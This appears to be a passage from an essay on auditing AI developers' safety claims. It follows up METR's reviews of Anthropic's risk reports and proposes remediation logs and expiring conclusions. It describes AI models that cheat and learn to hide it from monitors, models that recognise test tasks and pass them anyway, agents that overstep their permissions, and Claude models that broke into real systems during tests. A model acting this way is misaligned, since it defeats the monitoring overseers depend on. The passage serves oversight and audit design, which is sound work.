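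Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report in the table, shows that Anthropic took up the subject of monitoring. To close its March recommendation, METR would also need the share of sessions monitored before and after the expansion, and a test of whether the wider monitoring catches more. METR also recommended in March attacking the monitors to find weaknesses. Two weeks later it published the results of a three-week exercise at Anthropic that had found several new vulnerabilities, but the exercise must have begun before the recommendation came out.

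A later report can also drop an earlier fix. Anthropic's 2025 report stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. The 2026 report omitted this condition, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it. METR noticed the omission because it had reviewed both reports, which is a good reason to keep the same reviewer for at least two rounds.

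The staff survey is the best example of a finding that METR followed up on. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 participants thought Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. In March, METR pointed out that five had first answered otherwise and changed their minds after Anthropic contacted them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gave more detail in May. METR had seen summaries of the conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but one of the five had a missing answer, which Anthropic had counted as a "no".

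METR wrote two versions of the May review. The second left out one significant and one minor issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR promised, as it had in March, to publish another review if the corrected version affected its opinions. Its publication list includes no further review of the February report. Anthropic may have made the corrections as expected, or nobody may have checked. METR could settle this by adding a dated line to the original review.

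The autumn reviews had other purposes. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's written report, so they could not inspect a repair. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up their review as questioning the method but affirming that risk is low. The other four reviews, including the one METR published in November, also agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low while objecting to parts of Anthropic's case. A company whose reviewers always agree with its conclusion has little reason to hurry with better evidence. METR could change this by setting a date after which it would stop agreeing unless Anthropic had supplied the missing evidence.

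### Why a repair is hard to confirm

METR's March recommendations were about Opus 4.6, but by August Anthropic's risk report centred on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. If a new model doesn't show an old fault, the developer may have repaired the cause, or the new model may differ in a way that hides it. As XenoSpectrum reported, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about which of these explains the better behaviour of the Claude models that came after Mythos 5.

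A repair can also make the problem harder to detect. In its first review, METR worried that Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the cheating it caught, which may have taught the model to cheat more carefully. Suppose a model cheats 200 times in a month and the monitor detects 80% of cases, or 160. After retraining, the model cheats 150 times but hides it better, and the monitor detects only 20%, or 30. Detected cheating has fallen by 81%, but actual cheating has fallen by only 25%. The auditor therefore has to measure the monitor's detection rate again after the repair, for example with planted cases, before trusting its count.

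Sometimes a working safeguard doesn't cover every route to the model. Anthropic began using filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they didn't run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Auditors who tested only the public product would have found the filters in place and missed the 133 million exchanges that ran without them.

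Companies may also describe their repairs before they know the extent of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out changes the company made in the month after it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests. The company was then still planning METR's outside review. Nine days later, it described a fourth incident. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so the changes may well cover the fourth. But an auditor who had closed the matter in August would have recorded three incidents instead of four.

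### A remediation log

A remediation log is a table that the auditor and the developer maintain jointly, with one entry for each finding. It should stay in use if the auditor changes, and the public version should show at least the finding and its status. Here is an entry for an invented developer with monitoring like that in METR's March recommendation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The monitor reads 10% of coding agents' sessions and would miss most violations |
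| Severity | Significant: weakens the claim that the company would notice a rogue agent |
| Owner | Head of internal monitoring |
| Promised action | Read at least 95% of sessions (promised on 20 March) |
| Deadline | 30 June |
| Evidence of repair | The company's figures for July: 95% of sessions read |
| Follow-up test | On 18 August the auditor planted 100 violations, and the monitor caught 71 |
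| Status | Change made but not shown to work; reopened on 20 August |

If the auditor had relied on the July figures, it would have closed this entry. It knew from earlier tests that the monitor catches about 90% of the violations in sessions it reads, so at 95% coverage the monitor should have caught about 86 of the 100. It missed 29. The auditor found that 17 of these came from a new command-line tool whose sessions the company had left out of its count. The monitor had caught none of the violations from that tool, but it caught 71 of the other 83, or 86%, as expected. The repair worked wherever the company had installed it, and the remaining job was to extend it to the new tool.

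The owner should be a person with the authority to make the change. Without a deadline, a repair can be listed as "in progress" when nobody has worked on it for a year. METR's actual recommendation to Anthropic gave a starting figure and a target but no owner, deadline or follow-up test. The log also needs a status for refusals, with the company's reason and the auditor's reply. A developer may have a good reason to refuse, such as a cheaper measure that achieves the same thing, but readers need to see both sides to judge it.

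### When a conclusion should expire

Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire along with their assumptions, so each favourable conclusion needs a list of conditions. For the developer above, the conclusion might hold only while the monitor reads at least 90% of sessions, no new tool gives agents another route, and the company runs no model more capable than the one the auditor tested. If any of these conditions fails, readers should treat the answer as unknown until somebody checks again.

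An unfavourable finding should stay open until a follow-up test closes it, even if the model tested is no longer available. If unfavourable findings expired as favourable ones do, a developer could clear its record by updating the model.

The files of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models never change, so a second auditor could repeat OpenAI's tests years later. The conclusion can still go out of date, because attackers may find better ways to retrain the models or connect them to better tools. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models also covers only those available in August 2025.

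Brundage and colleagues recommend three kinds of check: periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance; reviews after major events, such as a new model or a serious incident; and continuous automated checks of things that change daily. The automated checks can be small. Suppose a repair has cut the rate at which an agent oversteps its permissions from 15% to 2%. After every weekly update, a program runs 100 tasks and alerts the auditor if the agent oversteps in six or more. If the true rate is still 2%, there will be a false alarm in about 1.5% of weeks, or less than once a year on average. If an update raises the rate to 10%, the program has a 94% chance of alerting the auditor that week. It would miss most small increases. A model could also learn to recognise the tasks and pass anyway, so the auditor needs to replace them regularly.

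### What follow-up costs a developer

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000. If every new model required a new full audit, a developer with six releases a year would pay $1.8 million to $3.6 million. One full audit and five narrow retests would cost $550,000 to $850,000, assuming $50,000 per retest. The largest developers could afford either, but a smaller company might not.

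Staff time is probably the more serious burden for large companies. METR's March review took about three weeks and involved more than two dozen questions, many of which only busy researchers could answer. Tight deadlines can also push engineers into a quick patch that hides the fault. The DSA audits show a different problem, since they produced hundreds of pages on whether procedures existed and much less on whether those procedures worked.

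It therefore makes sense to save independent follow-up tests for significant findings. The developer could report on minor ones itself, with the auditor checking a random sample. Keeping the log would add little work, since engineering teams already record the owner, deadline and status of ordinary software faults. The entry that takes the most work is the follow-up test, which the developer should not fill in for itself.
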